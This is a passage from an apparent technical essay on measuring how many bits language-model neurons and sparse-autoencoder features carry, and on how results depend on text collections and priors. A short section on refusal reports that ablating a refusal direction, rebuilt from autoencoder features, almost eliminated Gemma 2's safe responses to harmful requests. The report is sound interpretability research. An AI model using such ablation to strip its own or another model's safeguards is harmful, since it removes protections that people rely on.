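In the model that Tigges and colleagues tested, the bit count also depends on which tokens the prior covers. The model divides many of its neurons into groups called experts, and a component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. Suppose an expert receives one token in 32, and one of its neurons has an event on 3% of the tokens it receives. The event carries 5.06 bits if the prior covers only those tokens, but 10.06 bits if it covers all tokens. The other 5 bits reflect the router's choice. In a post on two models of this type, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them. Sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai did not test whether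 this also holds for the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

Researchers also have to decide which number in the model is the neuron's activation and what value counts as its resting state. Arora and colleagues compared the numbers inside a layer, before it multiplies them by its output weights, with the layer's outputs. They needed about a hundredth as many inner numbers as outputs to reproduce the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. With a better way of selecting them, about 200 inner numbers were enough for a nearly perfect match. This supports treating the inner numbers as the activations, although the comparison covers only four sets of simple sentences.

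In these tests, Arora and colleagues replaced the activations of all the other neurons with their averages over a dataset. Setting activations to zero is simpler, but it can put the model in a state it would not normally enter. If a neuron's average activation is far from zero, an event may be better defined as a large departure from that average, in which case the definition depends on the text collection.

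### Estimating information in many units at once

For one unit and a simple property, a researcher can estimate mutual information by counting how often each combination of activation and property occurs. Estimating how often rare combinations occur still takes a lot of text, just as the fly experiment took hundreds of repeats. As more units are considered together, the number of possible combinations soon exceeds the size of any practical sample.

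Goldfeld and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed for a good estimate grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Their network had no layer wider than 12 neurons, but guaranteeing accuracy to within about 1.2 bits would still have required 4 billion samples. They used 4 million after checking that more samples did not change the result. A language model's state can be much larger, with thousands of numbers.

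In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, David McAllester and Karl Stratos proved that if a method makes no assumptions about the distribution, the lower bound it can guarantee on mutual information grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples. A million texts with no repeats look much the same whether they come from a pool of 2⁵⁰ texts or 2⁵⁰⁰. A method without assumptions can guarantee roughly 20 bits from a million samples, and guaranteeing 100 bits would take more samples than anyone could collect. A larger estimate may still be correct, but it depends on assumptions about the distribution.

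### Information that a later layer can use

Mutual information also ignores how hard the information is to extract. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby noted that randomly reshuffling a network's input patterns leaves the mutual information unchanged, even if the result looks like a random code. For anyone who knows the key, a perfectly encrypted copy of a text contains as many bits about the text as a readable copy, but a layer that can only add and compare numbers could not use the encrypted copy.

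In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, published in 2020, Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed a measure that takes this into account. The researcher chooses a family V of permitted predictors, such as those that only take weighted sums of their inputs and convert the total to a probability. The usable information about a property Y in an activation or set of activations R is

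I_V(R→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|R)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average value of log₂(1/p) that any predictor in the family V can achieve without seeing R, where p is the probability it gives to the correct answer. H_V(Y|R) is the lowest average when the predictor can see R. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference between the two is ordinary mutual information.

Suppose two units each take the value 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of each other, and the property is whether their values differ. Together they determine the answer, so their mutual information with it is 1 bit. But no weighted sum of the two values separates the cases 0,1 and 1,0 from 0,0 and 1,1, and the best permitted prediction assigns 50% to each answer, so the usable information is zero. If the next layer contains a unit that is active exactly when the two values differ, that unit has 1 bit of usable information.

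Unlike mutual information with the input, usable information can therefore increase from one layer to the next, which makes it better suited to measuring what a layer has computed. It is also easier to estimate when the family of predictors is simple. But the researcher must justify the choice of family, and the result still depends on the collection of texts used for averaging. If the two values in the example differed in only 1% of cases, the unit in the next layer would have 0.08 bits of usable information instead of 1.

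## Position neurons in OPT: the spike formula applied to a language model

A token's position in a text is convenient for counting bits because researchers know it exactly and control how often each position appears. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) measured how much the firing of single neurons depends on position. They used the same formula for the information in a yes-or-no response from which Brenner and colleagues derived bits per spike. The result depends on the length of the texts, and some neurons count as position neurons at one length but not at another.

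### The models, the texts and the formula

The models are from OPT, Meta's family of open language models, which have 125 million to 66 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). OPT uses ReLU, so each activation is either zero or positive. Voita and colleagues counted every nonzero activation as an event, and here a neuron "fires" when its activation is nonzero.

The texts came from Wikipedia, a set of mathematics problems and a collection of computer code. Every text filled the window, the stretch of text that the model processes at once, which was 2,048 tokens long. For a window of T tokens, the information between firing and position is

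I(act; pos) = (1/T) Σ_pos { fr(pos) log[fr(pos)/fr] + [1 − fr(pos)] log[(1 − fr(pos))/(1 − fr)] }

Here fr(pos) is the fraction of texts in which the neuron fires at a given position, and fr is its firing frequency over all positions. Each term has a counterpart in the formula for spikes in short time bins.

| Spikes in time bins | Neurons in OPT | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus s | Position pos | What the event is informative about |
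| P(s) | 1/T | Prior |
| p(s) | fr(pos) | Response model |
| p̄ | fr | Average probability of an event |
| One time bin | One token | Unit in which events either happen or do not |

Every text filled the window, so every position occurred equally often and the prior is uniform. The result is in bits per token if the logarithms are base 2, but Voita and colleagues do not state which base they used. They called a neuron positional if its score was above 0.05.

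Sampling error is a minor problem here. With 1,000 texts, a neuron that fired independently of position would seem to carry less than 0.001 bits.

Some positional neurons were almost perfect indicators of position, firing throughout certain ranges and nowhere else, whatever the text. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons switched on and off repeatedly along the window. Their patterns were shifted copies of one another and together covered all the positions. These "oscillatory" neurons were the most common positional type in models below 6.7 billion parameters, but the larger models had none. Positional neurons in the larger models had broader patterns. Some, for example, never fired in one part of the window and fired only some of the time elsewhere. Voita and colleagues conclude that larger models track absolute position less exactly.

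### What happens when the window is shorter

Suppose a neuron always fires on the first 128 positions of a 2,048-token window and never afterwards. If all positions are equally likely, an activation narrows the 2,048 possible positions to 128, which conveys log₂(2,048/128) = 4 bits. A silence leaves 1,920 positions and conveys 0.093 bits. The average is 1/16 × 4 + 15/16 × 0.093, or 0.34 bits per token.

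In a 256-token window, the same neuron fires on half the positions. Whether or not it fires, its output rules out half of the 256 positions, so the neuron carries 1 bit per activation and 1 bit per token.

The neuron behaves identically in both windows. In a model like OPT, each activation depends only on the current token and the ones before it, so cutting off the end of a text cannot change earlier activations. This makes position a cleaner test of the range's effect than the experiments on the fly's H1 neuron, because H1 adapted when the stimuli changed.

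The table compares this neuron with three other idealised ones. One fires only on the first 10 positions, one fires only after position 1,024, and one alternates between 128 positions on and 128 off.

| Window (tokens) | First 128: bits per activation | First 128: bits per token | First 10: bits per token | After 1,024: bits per token | Alternating: bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 4 | 0.34 | 0.045 | 1 | 1 |
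| 1,024 | 3 | 0.54 | 0.079 | 0 | 1 |
| 512 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.139 | 0 | 1 |
| 256 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.238 | 0 | 1 |

Shortening the window can raise the information per token, reduce it to zero or leave it unchanged. The alternating neuron's value stays the same because every window in the table contains the same proportion of "on" positions. Voita and colleagues used the same window for all models. The difference between small and large models could look larger or smaller at another length, because the scores of the small models' oscillatory neurons would probably change less in a shorter window than those of the large models' broad patterns.

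The neuron that fires on the first 10 positions scores 0.045 bits with a window of 2,048 tokens and 0.079 bits with a window of 1,024, so it passes the threshold of 0.05 only with the shorter window. The same is true with natural logarithms, which give 0.031 and 0.055 nats.

Voita and colleagues began their search after noticing neurons that fired only at the first few positions. A neuron of this kind that fires on exactly the first three carries 9.4 bits per activation but only 0.016 bits per token in the full window, so it would fail their test.

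Meanwhile, a neuron that depends mostly on the text can pass. If it fires on 66% of tokens in the first half of the window and 34% in the second, it scores 0.075 bits, or 0.052 nats. The entropy of its on-off response is 1 bit, so knowing the position removes only 7.5% of the uncertainty about whether it fires, compared with all of it for the first-10 neuron. Dividing each neuron's information by the entropy of its response would distinguish the two, but in a 1,024-token window the text-dependent neuron would fire on 66% of tokens throughout, and its 7.5% would fall to zero.

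The prior can also change while the range stays the same. Most real collections contain texts of different lengths, so early positions occur more often than late ones. Suppose there are three 256-token texts for every 2,048-token text. The first 128 positions then make up 2/11 of all tokens instead of 1/16. The neuron that fires on them carries 2.46 bits per activation instead of 4, and 0.68 bits per token instead of 0.34.

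### Why dividing by the firing frequency gives 5.4 bits

Each activation carries 4 bits, but dividing the 0.34 bits per token by the firing frequency of 1/16 gives 5.4. The result is higher because it includes the information from silent tokens. There are 15 silent tokens for every activation, each carrying 0.093 bits, which adds 1.4 bits.

Brenner and colleagues' formula ignores the information carried by silences, and this is valid only when an event is improbable for every stimulus. A neuron that always fires at some positions violates that condition, even if it rarely fires overall.

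The discrepancy also depends on the window length. For the first-128 neuron, the division gives 5.4 bits per activation instead of 4 at 2,048 tokens, which is about a third too high, and 2 bits instead of 1 at 256 tokens. Shortening the time bins shrinks this error for spikes, but tokens can't be shortened. The higher figure includes information from the neuron's silences, while the lower one measures only what someone learns from seeing it fire. Both are valid, so a published figure for a model unit needs to specify whether it includes the silences.

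### Firing patterns across different kinds of text

Voita and colleagues checked one of their assumptions and report that the strongest patterns were the same across the text sources. They take this as evidence that position alone determines when those neurons fire.

The check matters because a neuron can score highly on pooled data even if its firing does not depend on position alone. Suppose a neuron fires on the first 128 positions of every code file but never in Wikipedia or the mathematics problems. If each source supplies a third of the data, the neuron scores 0.089 bits and passes the threshold, although its firing depends on the type of text as much as on position.

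In the terms used for spikes, the comparison tests whether the response model stays the same when the mix of texts changes. It does not test the effect of changing the prior over positions, which was uniform over 2,048 positions for every source. With a stable response model, a researcher can use the curve of firing frequency against position to recompute the information for a shorter window or an uneven prior in a few lines of arithmetic, without running the language model again. Short texts of a different kind might produce a different curve, which the researcher would have to measure.

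### Position in models with other designs

OPT is an old design. Its models use ReLU and receive an explicit signal for each absolute position, and later work has varied both choices.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, applied the same procedure to models that use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. They found similar position neurons, mostly in the first three layers. They thought this somewhat surprising because GPT-2 also receives a signal for each absolute position and could have learned the same outputs directly from that signal. GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens, so a neuron that fired on the first 10 positions would score at least 0.079 bits there and pass a threshold that it fails in OPT's full window.

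Neurons can develop strong positional patterns without an explicit position signal. Voita and colleagues trained two versions of the 125-million-parameter model, one with position signals and one without, and both developed such neurons. Only the version with signals developed oscillatory neurons, which appeared late in training, between 150,000 and 300,000 batches of text.

Many newer models, including Llama and Qwen, use rotary encoding, which gives attention heads the distance between two tokens rather than their absolute positions. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) found in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* that absolute position still affects attention in these models. They predicted each head's attention scores from distance alone, then added absolute position and measured how much more of the variation they could explain. In Llama-3.2-3B, the gain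 was about 0.30 for tokens in the first five positions and 0.003 for those after the first 200.

Part of the effect arises because a token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The second token divides its attention between two tokens and the hundredth among a hundred. The number of tokens sharing attention therefore grows with position, and its relative change from one token to the next is largest at the start. Ruscio and colleagues also replaced natural text with random tokens in a smaller Llama model and got almost the same average gain, which is a stricter test of independence from content than comparing Wikipedia with code.

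Their measure covers attention scores rather than neurons and is not in bits, but it depends on length in the same way. In the smaller Llama model, the average gain was flat up to about 80 tokens and then fell roughly with the square root of the length. A unit that responds mainly to the start of a text will look less positional when a researcher averages over longer texts.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The researchers found ten features that respond to a different kind of position, the number of characters since the last line break. Each feature covers a range of counts, with about two active at a time, and the researchers compare them to place cells.

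The line width corresponds to the window in the spike formula. One feature was active when the character count in a line was about 35 to 55. If it fired on exactly those counts, and all counts up to the line width were equally likely, an activation would carry about 2.8 bits in 150-character lines and 1.5 bits in 60-character lines. In 30-character lines the feature would never fire. Gurnee and colleagues wrapped their test texts at widths from 15 to 150 characters, so low counts, which occur in every line, were more common than high ones. Bits calculated from those texts would therefore reflect a prior that is far from uniform.

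### Neurons that never fired

Voita and colleagues also found many "dead" neurons, which never fired on a test set of more than 20 million tokens. For this test they added European Parliament proceedings, legal texts, medical abstracts, and technical questions and answers. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of neurons were dead. The dead neurons were all in the first half of the network.

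Under the prior given by those texts, a dead neuron carries zero bits per token about position or anything else. Its bits per activation are undefined because it has no activations to average over. If it activated once in 20 million tokens, it would carry 24 bits per activation about the text so far, but its information per token would still round to zero.

These neurons may be silent because nothing makes them fire, or because they respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. Voita and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. The second is plausible because many of the active neurons in the same layers respond to very few tokens. In the largest model, 5,351 neurons each detect only a handful of tokens, usually variants of one word such as "weather". A neuron that detects something absent from the sample would look dead. If it fired on 1% of the tokens in a different collection,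 such as one of knitting patterns, it would carry 6.6 bits per activation and 0.08 bits per token in that collection.

A larger sample can help distinguish neurons that rarely activate from those that never do. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (Wild and Anderson, 2024) counted silent neurons in a six-layer model over samples of two sizes.

| Layer | Silent over a 512-token text | Silent over 8,192 tokens |
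|---|---|---|
| First | 87.8% | 86.7% |
| Last | 42.0% | 4.4% |

Most last-layer neurons that stayed silent for one text fired somewhere in the larger sample, which had sixteen times as much text, but hardly any of the silent first-layer neurons did. Wild and Anderson then tested whether the silent neurons mattered. One twentieth of the way through training, they permanently switched off every neuron that had not fired in one batch of 8,192 tokens, about 30% of the total. The model's accuracy during the rest of training did not differ measurably from that of a normal run. Performance collapsed when they instead switched off the same proportion of neurons at random.

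This is good evidence that the silent neurons were useless for the web text on which the model trained, but they might still respond to other kinds of text. *Aurora* (2026), a paper on a training method, comes closer to testing this. It identified dead neurons in the language model Rnj-1 on four datasets covering mathematics, code and ordinary language, and more than 99% of the neurons that were dead on one were dead on all four. In another model, Laguna-XS.2, about 28% of the neurons in the first layer were dead on every dataset tested. *Aurora* used a different criterion for dead neurons, based partly on training updates accumulated over 1,000 steps. Still, the agreement across datasets makes it unlikely that most of these neurons specialize in one common type of text.

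Neither four common types of text nor a very large collection covers all possible inputs. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then used the descriptions to write new texts. These texts made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, 500 times the size of the one used for OPT. A search aimed at one neuron can therefore find inputs that a large sample misses. The experiment used active neurons, so it does not show that dead neurons can be made to fire, but the same approach could be tried on neurons that appear dead.

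Whether a model has dead neurons also depends on its design. OPT's 350-million-parameter model has none, and Voita and colleagues point out that it rescales its activations after each block of computation, while the other OPT models do so before. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found consistently few dead neurons in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models and attributes this to the SiLU activation function, whose output is almost never exactly zero. According to *Prox* (2026), gated neurons that use SiLU are now the most widely adopted type. Researchers can only call these neurons dead relative to a chosen threshold, and a threshold just above zero can mislead because it ignores negative outputs. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes a neuron linked to the word "again" whose effect in some contexts depends on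 a negative SiLU output.

Some models still produce exact zeros. *BitSparse* (2026) measured Nemotron-H-8B, which squares the output of ReLU, and found that about 93% of its activations were zero. Some researchers encourage zeros because a computer can skip the corresponding arithmetic. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), a training penalty on activations left more than 30% of neurons silent over a step of about a million tokens, with no evident loss of performance at the recommended setting.

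The choice of prior has a practical consequence for such models. An engineer who wants a smaller model could delete every neuron that never fires on a test collection. The model's outputs on that collection would stay the same, so tests on it could not reveal whether any of the deleted neurons respond to other inputs.

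## A feature for Arabic script: how the text collection sets the bit count

A researcher can make every position in a text equally common by cutting all the texts to the same length. There is no similarly simple choice for how common each script or subject should be, so the mix of texts in the collection becomes the prior. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) described a feature that is active mainly on Arabic script. The percentages they reported imply that each activation carries about 7 bits of information on whether the current token is Arabic. If half the tokens in the collection were Arabic, it would carry 1 bit.

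### Seven bits or one

The feature comes from a very small language model that Anthropic built for research, with a single layer of 512 neurons. Its training text was the Pile, a large public collection that includes web pages, books and computer code. Bricken and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the neurons' activations and obtained 4,096 features. One of them responds to Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which all use the Arabic script. No single neuron matches this feature, and the one with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

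Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. An activation therefore raises the probability of Arabic from 0.0013 to 0.81, and Brenner and colleagues' formula for the information per event gives

0.81 × log₂(0.81/0.0013) + 0.19 × log₂(0.19/0.9987) = 7.52 − 0.45 = 7.07 bits

A feature that never fired on anything else would reach log₂(1/0.0013), or 9.6 bits.

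To change only the prior, we have to keep fixed the probability that the feature fires on an Arabic token and the probability that it fires on any other token. The published percentages give only the ratio of these probabilities, but that is enough, because bits per activation depend only on the ratio and the prior. The odds that a token is Arabic are 0.0013 to 0.9987 before we observe an activation and 0.81 to 0.19 after, so the feature is about 3,300 times as likely to fire on an Arabic token as on another one.

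Bits per token also depend on how often the feature misses Arabic tokens. The last column of the table assumes that the feature fires on half of them.

| Share of Arabic in the text | Probability of Arabic after an activation | Bits per activation | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 25% | 2.5 | 0.0005 |
| 0.13% (training text) | 81% | 7.1 | 0.006 |
| 1% | 97% | 6.3 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 99.7% | 3.3 | 0.19 |
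| 50% | 99.97% | 1.0 | 0.31 |

As with the unreliable four-picture cell, bits per activation rise and then fall as the preferred input becomes rarer. They peak at about 7.2 bits, when Arabic makes up roughly 0.2% of the text, which is close to its share of the training text. Moving from the training text to the half-Arabic collection cuts the bits per activation to a seventh and multiplies the bits per token by about 50, although the model's weights stay the same.

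The prior can also hide differences between strong and weak activations. Bricken and colleagues found that Arabic accounts for 25% of the tokens on which the feature is barely active and 98% of those where its activation exceeds 5. With the training text as the prior, a barely active feature carries 1.6 bits and a strongly active one carries 9.3. In the half-Arabic collection, both carry about 1 bit, so a researcher using that collection to choose a threshold would see almost no reason to prefer a high one.

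### Why rare units get high scores

The 7.1 bits concern one property of the current token. If we ask instead about the whole text up to that token, the answer is log₂(1/f), the expression that gave every neuron with a threshold at the 97th percentile 5.06 bits. It follows from the same formula, because a unit without noise has a probability of firing, p(s), of either 1 or 0 for each text:

Σ_s P(s) [p(s)/f] log₂[p(s)/f] = f × (1/f) × log₂(1/f) = log₂(1/f)

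Only the texts on which the unit fires contribute to the sum, and together they have probability f. The measure therefore ranks units by how rarely they fire, and a unit that fires on every mention of a rare disease gets the same number of bits as one that fires equally often on arbitrary, unrelated tokens.

If the Arabic feature fires on half of all Arabic tokens, its firing frequency is about 0.08%, and each activation carries 10.3 bits about the text so far. Of these, 7.1 bits concern whether the token is Arabic, and another 0.8 come from the feature selecting only half of the Arabic tokens. The remaining 2.4 come from false alarms, which count as informative because they are a tiny part of all non-Arabic text.

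A ranking by rarity can also favour units that another researcher would not find. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same activations from GPT-2, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other autoencoders contained a close match, and unstable if at most 5% did. Unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44%. At those rates, an unstable feature carries 9.1 bits per activation about the text so far, and a stable one carries 7.8.

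Unstable features had more bits per activation, yet they mattered less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some features of each kind, taking four times as many unstable ones to allow for their lower frequency and weaker activations. Removing the stable features still damaged the model's predictions much more. Automatic descriptions of unstable features were also more likely to refer to fragments of words, with "substring" appearing in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% for stable features. As a group, though, unstable features cover much the same part of the model's activation space in every run, so they are not pure noise.

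Bits per token reverse the order, at about 0.019 for a feature with the unstable group's average frequency and 0.041 for one with the stable group's. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argue for a similar correction when scoring how interpretable features are. A plain average over features can be misleading, because an autoencoder can score well even if its most frequently active features are hard to interpret. They explored weighting each score by the feature's frequency. These weights also depend on the text collection, and the team used chat text so that features common in conversations would count for more.

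Bricken and colleagues had hoped to choose among whole autoencoders by finding the one that minimised the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data. They abandoned the idea as a general guide because the total did not generally track how interpretable the features seemed or how few were active at once. Their measure was not log₂(1/f), but the result is a reason not to treat any bit count as a measure of meaning.

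### One neuron, three apparent meanings

So far the feature's label, "Arabic script", has stayed the same while the prior changed. But researchers infer the labels of most units from examples, usually the texts that activate the unit most, so a different text collection can change the label as well as the number of bits.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found this by accident in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). BERT is an early language model from Google, and by "neuron" they mean one of the 768 numbers its final layer uses to summarise a sentence. Neuron 221 at first seemed easy to interpret. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most were about the meanings of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they began with a date and described an event, such as a battle in 1940 or plans for a football stadium in 2006. In a collection of novels, they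 described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

The researchers then ran a more careful test on 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora, two sets from Wikipedia, and the novels. They showed annotators groups of ten sentences and asked whether the sentences in each group had something in common. Each group contained either the sentences that most activated a neuron, the sentences that scored highest along a random direction (a random weighted sum of the 768 numbers), or a random sample. The annotators knew which collection a group came from, but not whether its sentences were top examples or a random sample.

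| Source of the ten sentences | Number examined | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four collections. The comparison with random directions is the most damaging result, because nobody expects a random direction to represent a concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns partly to BERT placing similar sentences near one another, which makes the ten sentences furthest in almost any direction likely to be neighbours and share a topic. Each collection also occupies its own region of BERT's space, so its furthest sentences differ from those of the other collections. Some annotators found far more patterns than others, so their readiness to see patterns probably contributed too.

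A bit count could make such a neuron look precise. If we count an event each time a sentence ranks among the neuron's top ten, an event carries log₂(164,246/10), or 14.0 bits, in the Quora collection and log₂(58,645/10), or 12.5 bits, in the smaller of the two Wikipedia sets. The figures differ only because the collections differ in size, and a random direction would get the same two figures.

Some neurons had a consistent relation to particular words across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether each of 915 common words and pieces of words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of the pairs of neuron and word. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four collections, though that is still far more than chance would produce. Because so few pairs were consistent across all four, a single collection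 is a poor way to identify them.

More recent work on sparse autoencoders shows both outcomes. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) used a language model to describe features of Pythia-160M, a small open model, from examples in four text collections. One feature seemed to concern descriptions of products and services in general web text, but disclosures and directives in Wikipedia. The Wikipedia description was much worse at predicting when the feature would fire. Another feature seemed to concern biological pathogens in most collections and computer viruses in code. Its descriptions predicted its activity about equally well, which suggests that the feature represents a broader concept of viruses or infection.

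Testing a label on other text collections can therefore show that it holds in only one collection. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out in a review of the BERT result that whether the model uses the direction at all is a separate, causal question. Bricken and colleagues addressed that question for the Arabic feature by setting its activation to zero. The model became worse at predicting Arabic characters, which is much stronger evidence for the label than a list of examples.

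Another approach labels features without using a text collection. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, multiply a feature's weights by those of the language model to calculate which tokens tend to switch the feature on and which tokens it makes more likely. In Google's Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of features were linked to a coherent group of output tokens, such as variants of "trust". This method cannot give a number of bits, because that also depends on how often each text occurs, and the weights determine only how a feature responds to each text.

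### Autoencoders trained on different text

BERT's neurons were the same in every collection. With a sparse autoencoder, the text that researchers choose for training also affects which features there are to measure.

Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Each had 32,768 features and learned from 400 million tokens, one from the Pile and the other from a collection of conversations with chatbots. They then measured how much of the variation in the model's activations each autoencoder reproduced, and how many features it used per token on average.

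| Training text | Variation reproduced: conversations | Variation reproduced: Pile | Active features: conversations | Active features: Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 81.2% | 74.2% | 57 | 71 |
| Pile | 75.4% | 80.8% | 75 | 63 |

Each autoencoder did better on the kind of text it was trained on, but an average bit count would barely reflect this. When the Pile autoencoder is run on conversations instead of the Pile, the average frequency of its features rises from 63 to 75 in 32,768. At those frequencies, the information an activation carries about the text so far falls from 9.0 to 8.8 bits.

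The difference was much larger for refusal. Chat models refuse many harmful requests, and earlier work had traced this behaviour to a single direction in a model's activations, calculated as the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Kissane and colleagues tried to rebuild this direction from each autoencoder's features. It took more than 32 features from the Pile autoencoder to do better than one feature from the conversation autoencoder. They suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for an autoencoder with a limited number of features to learn one for them.

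They also trained autoencoders on the base model, which is Qwen before its training as a chatbot. An autoencoder trained on the base model's activations on conversations reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile. For this task, the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model version.

Kissane and colleagues trained only one autoencoder on each collection for each version of the model, so chance could account for some of the difference between individual features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of the features in a 131,000-feature autoencoder for Llama 3 8B reappeared when they changed the random seed and kept the text the same. The overlap fell as they added features and rose with longer training. Anyone who compares the bits of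 individual features across training collections should first compare two seeds on one collection.

The training text also affects the agreement between seeds. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of autoencoders trained from different seeds on Pythia 2.8B, a model not trained to follow instructions. The two autoencoders shared 29% of their features when the training text was generated by the model, but only 13% when it came from FLAN, a large set of instructions and answers. The choice between ordinary web collections made much less difference. For a small Llama model, the overlap was about 58% with both the Pile and FineWeb.

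Later studies support the finding that autoencoders reproduce familiar text better. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained autoencoders for Gemma 2 only on medical questions and answers. These reproduced about 15–20% more of the variation than general-purpose autoencoders of the same size. Smith and colleagues trained autoencoders further on conversations and got better results at detecting harmful requests, including disguised ones of a kind absent from the training examples. The extra training closed only about half the gap to a simple classifier that used the model's activations directly, so unsuitable training text was not the only problem.

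Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) provide the main counterevidence in *Feature Drift*. They trained autoencoders on general text for six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Switching to conversations increased the unexplained variation by only about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. They conclude that general-purpose features transfer well. If the 5% means percentage points, it matches the loss from Kissane and colleagues' Pile autoencoder almost exactly, so the two studies disagree more about the importance of the loss than about its size.

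Galichin and colleagues also tested refusal in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. A combination of 64 general-purpose features only roughly matched the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.51, where 1 is a perfect match. But removing even this approximation from the model's activations almost eliminated its safe responses to harmful requests. So an autoencoder that wasn't trained on conversations already had the relevant features, although the information was spread over dozens of them. The bit count for any one feature would greatly understate what the model represents about refusal. Training the autoencoder on conversations might concentrate that information in a single feature with a much higher bit count.

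### What reweighting can correct

A change of text collection can mean a different mix of the same kinds of text, or it can introduce kinds that the researcher never sampled. A researcher can correct for a different mix with arithmetic. Suppose the collection contains several kinds of text, kind k makes up a share w_k of the tokens, and the unit fires on a fraction f_k of the tokens of that kind. Then

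f = Σ_k w_k f_k

Bits per activation about the kind of text = Σ_k w_k (f_k/f) log₂(f_k/f)

Once the researcher has measured every f_k, they can calculate the result for any set of shares, as with the firing curves of the position neurons. The table for the Arabic feature shows this calculation for two kinds of text.

The correction needs enough examples of each kind. Bricken and colleagues used about 40 million tokens for some of their tests. If 0.13% of the tokens are Arabic, a sample of that size contains about 52,000 Arabic tokens, plenty to estimate how often one feature fires on them.

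It also assumes that f_k stays the same, which may fail if a kind of text is itself a mixture. In a set of random examples, the Arabic feature did not fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and a different feature fired instead. Urdu and Farsi use the same script but have no such article. The feature could therefore fire on Arabic script at a different rate in a collection with more Urdu and less Arabic, even if the script's share of the text stayed at 0.13%. Treating the languages as separate kinds would solve this problem if the sample contained enough of each.

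Reweighting cannot account for a kind of text that is missing from the sample, because its f_k is unknown. Dead neurons are the extreme case, since they stay at zero however the sample is reweighted.

Results on familiar text may not indicate how large the change will be. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, trained an autoencoder for a Qwen model on English educational web pages. It reproduced 72% of the variation on general text but only 46% on Russian. Adding 1,024 features trained on Russian raised the Russian figure to 73% and left the result on general text unchanged. A ready-made autoencoder for a Llama model did almost as well on Russian (66%) as on general text (67%). *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* similarly found that individual features that indicated whether a question was answerable in one set of questions transferred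 inconsistently to others.

Text missing from the original sample could change the bit count for the Arabic feature. Suppose the training text contained nothing in some other script, and a new collection is the same except that 1% of its tokens are in that script. If the feature never fires on the new script, an activation still carries 7.1 bits about whether the token is Arabic. If it fires on half of the new tokens, the figure drops to 0.6 bits, because most activations now come from the new script. If it fires on all of them, the figure is 0.2 bits. These values again assume that the feature fires on half of all Arabic tokens. Reweighting the original sample cannot narrow the range of 0.2 to 7.1 bits, but running the model on a few thousand tokens of the new script would.

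## Should a prior-sensitivity check be required for language-model units?

An activation of the Arabic-script feature carries 7 bits under one text mix and 1 bit under another, while switching among three smooth priors barely changed the estimate for Singh and Levy's simulated neuron. A reader cannot tell from a single published number how much it depends on the prior. A prior-sensitivity check would show this by recomputing the estimate under several priors and ranges and reporting the spread. No published study appears to have done this for an individual unit of a language model, though a few come close.

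### How the check works

1. Name the property of the input and list its classes, such as code, prose and other text.
2. Fix the event and the noise: the threshold, its sign, and any rounding or added noise.
3. Run the model on text from each class and measure the fraction of tokens on which the unit has an event.
4. Compute bits per activation and bits per token under the main text mix.
5. Recompute both under other mixes of the same classes.
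6. Add, remove or split classes and compute again.
7. Report the lowest and highest values, and whether the units under comparison keep their order.

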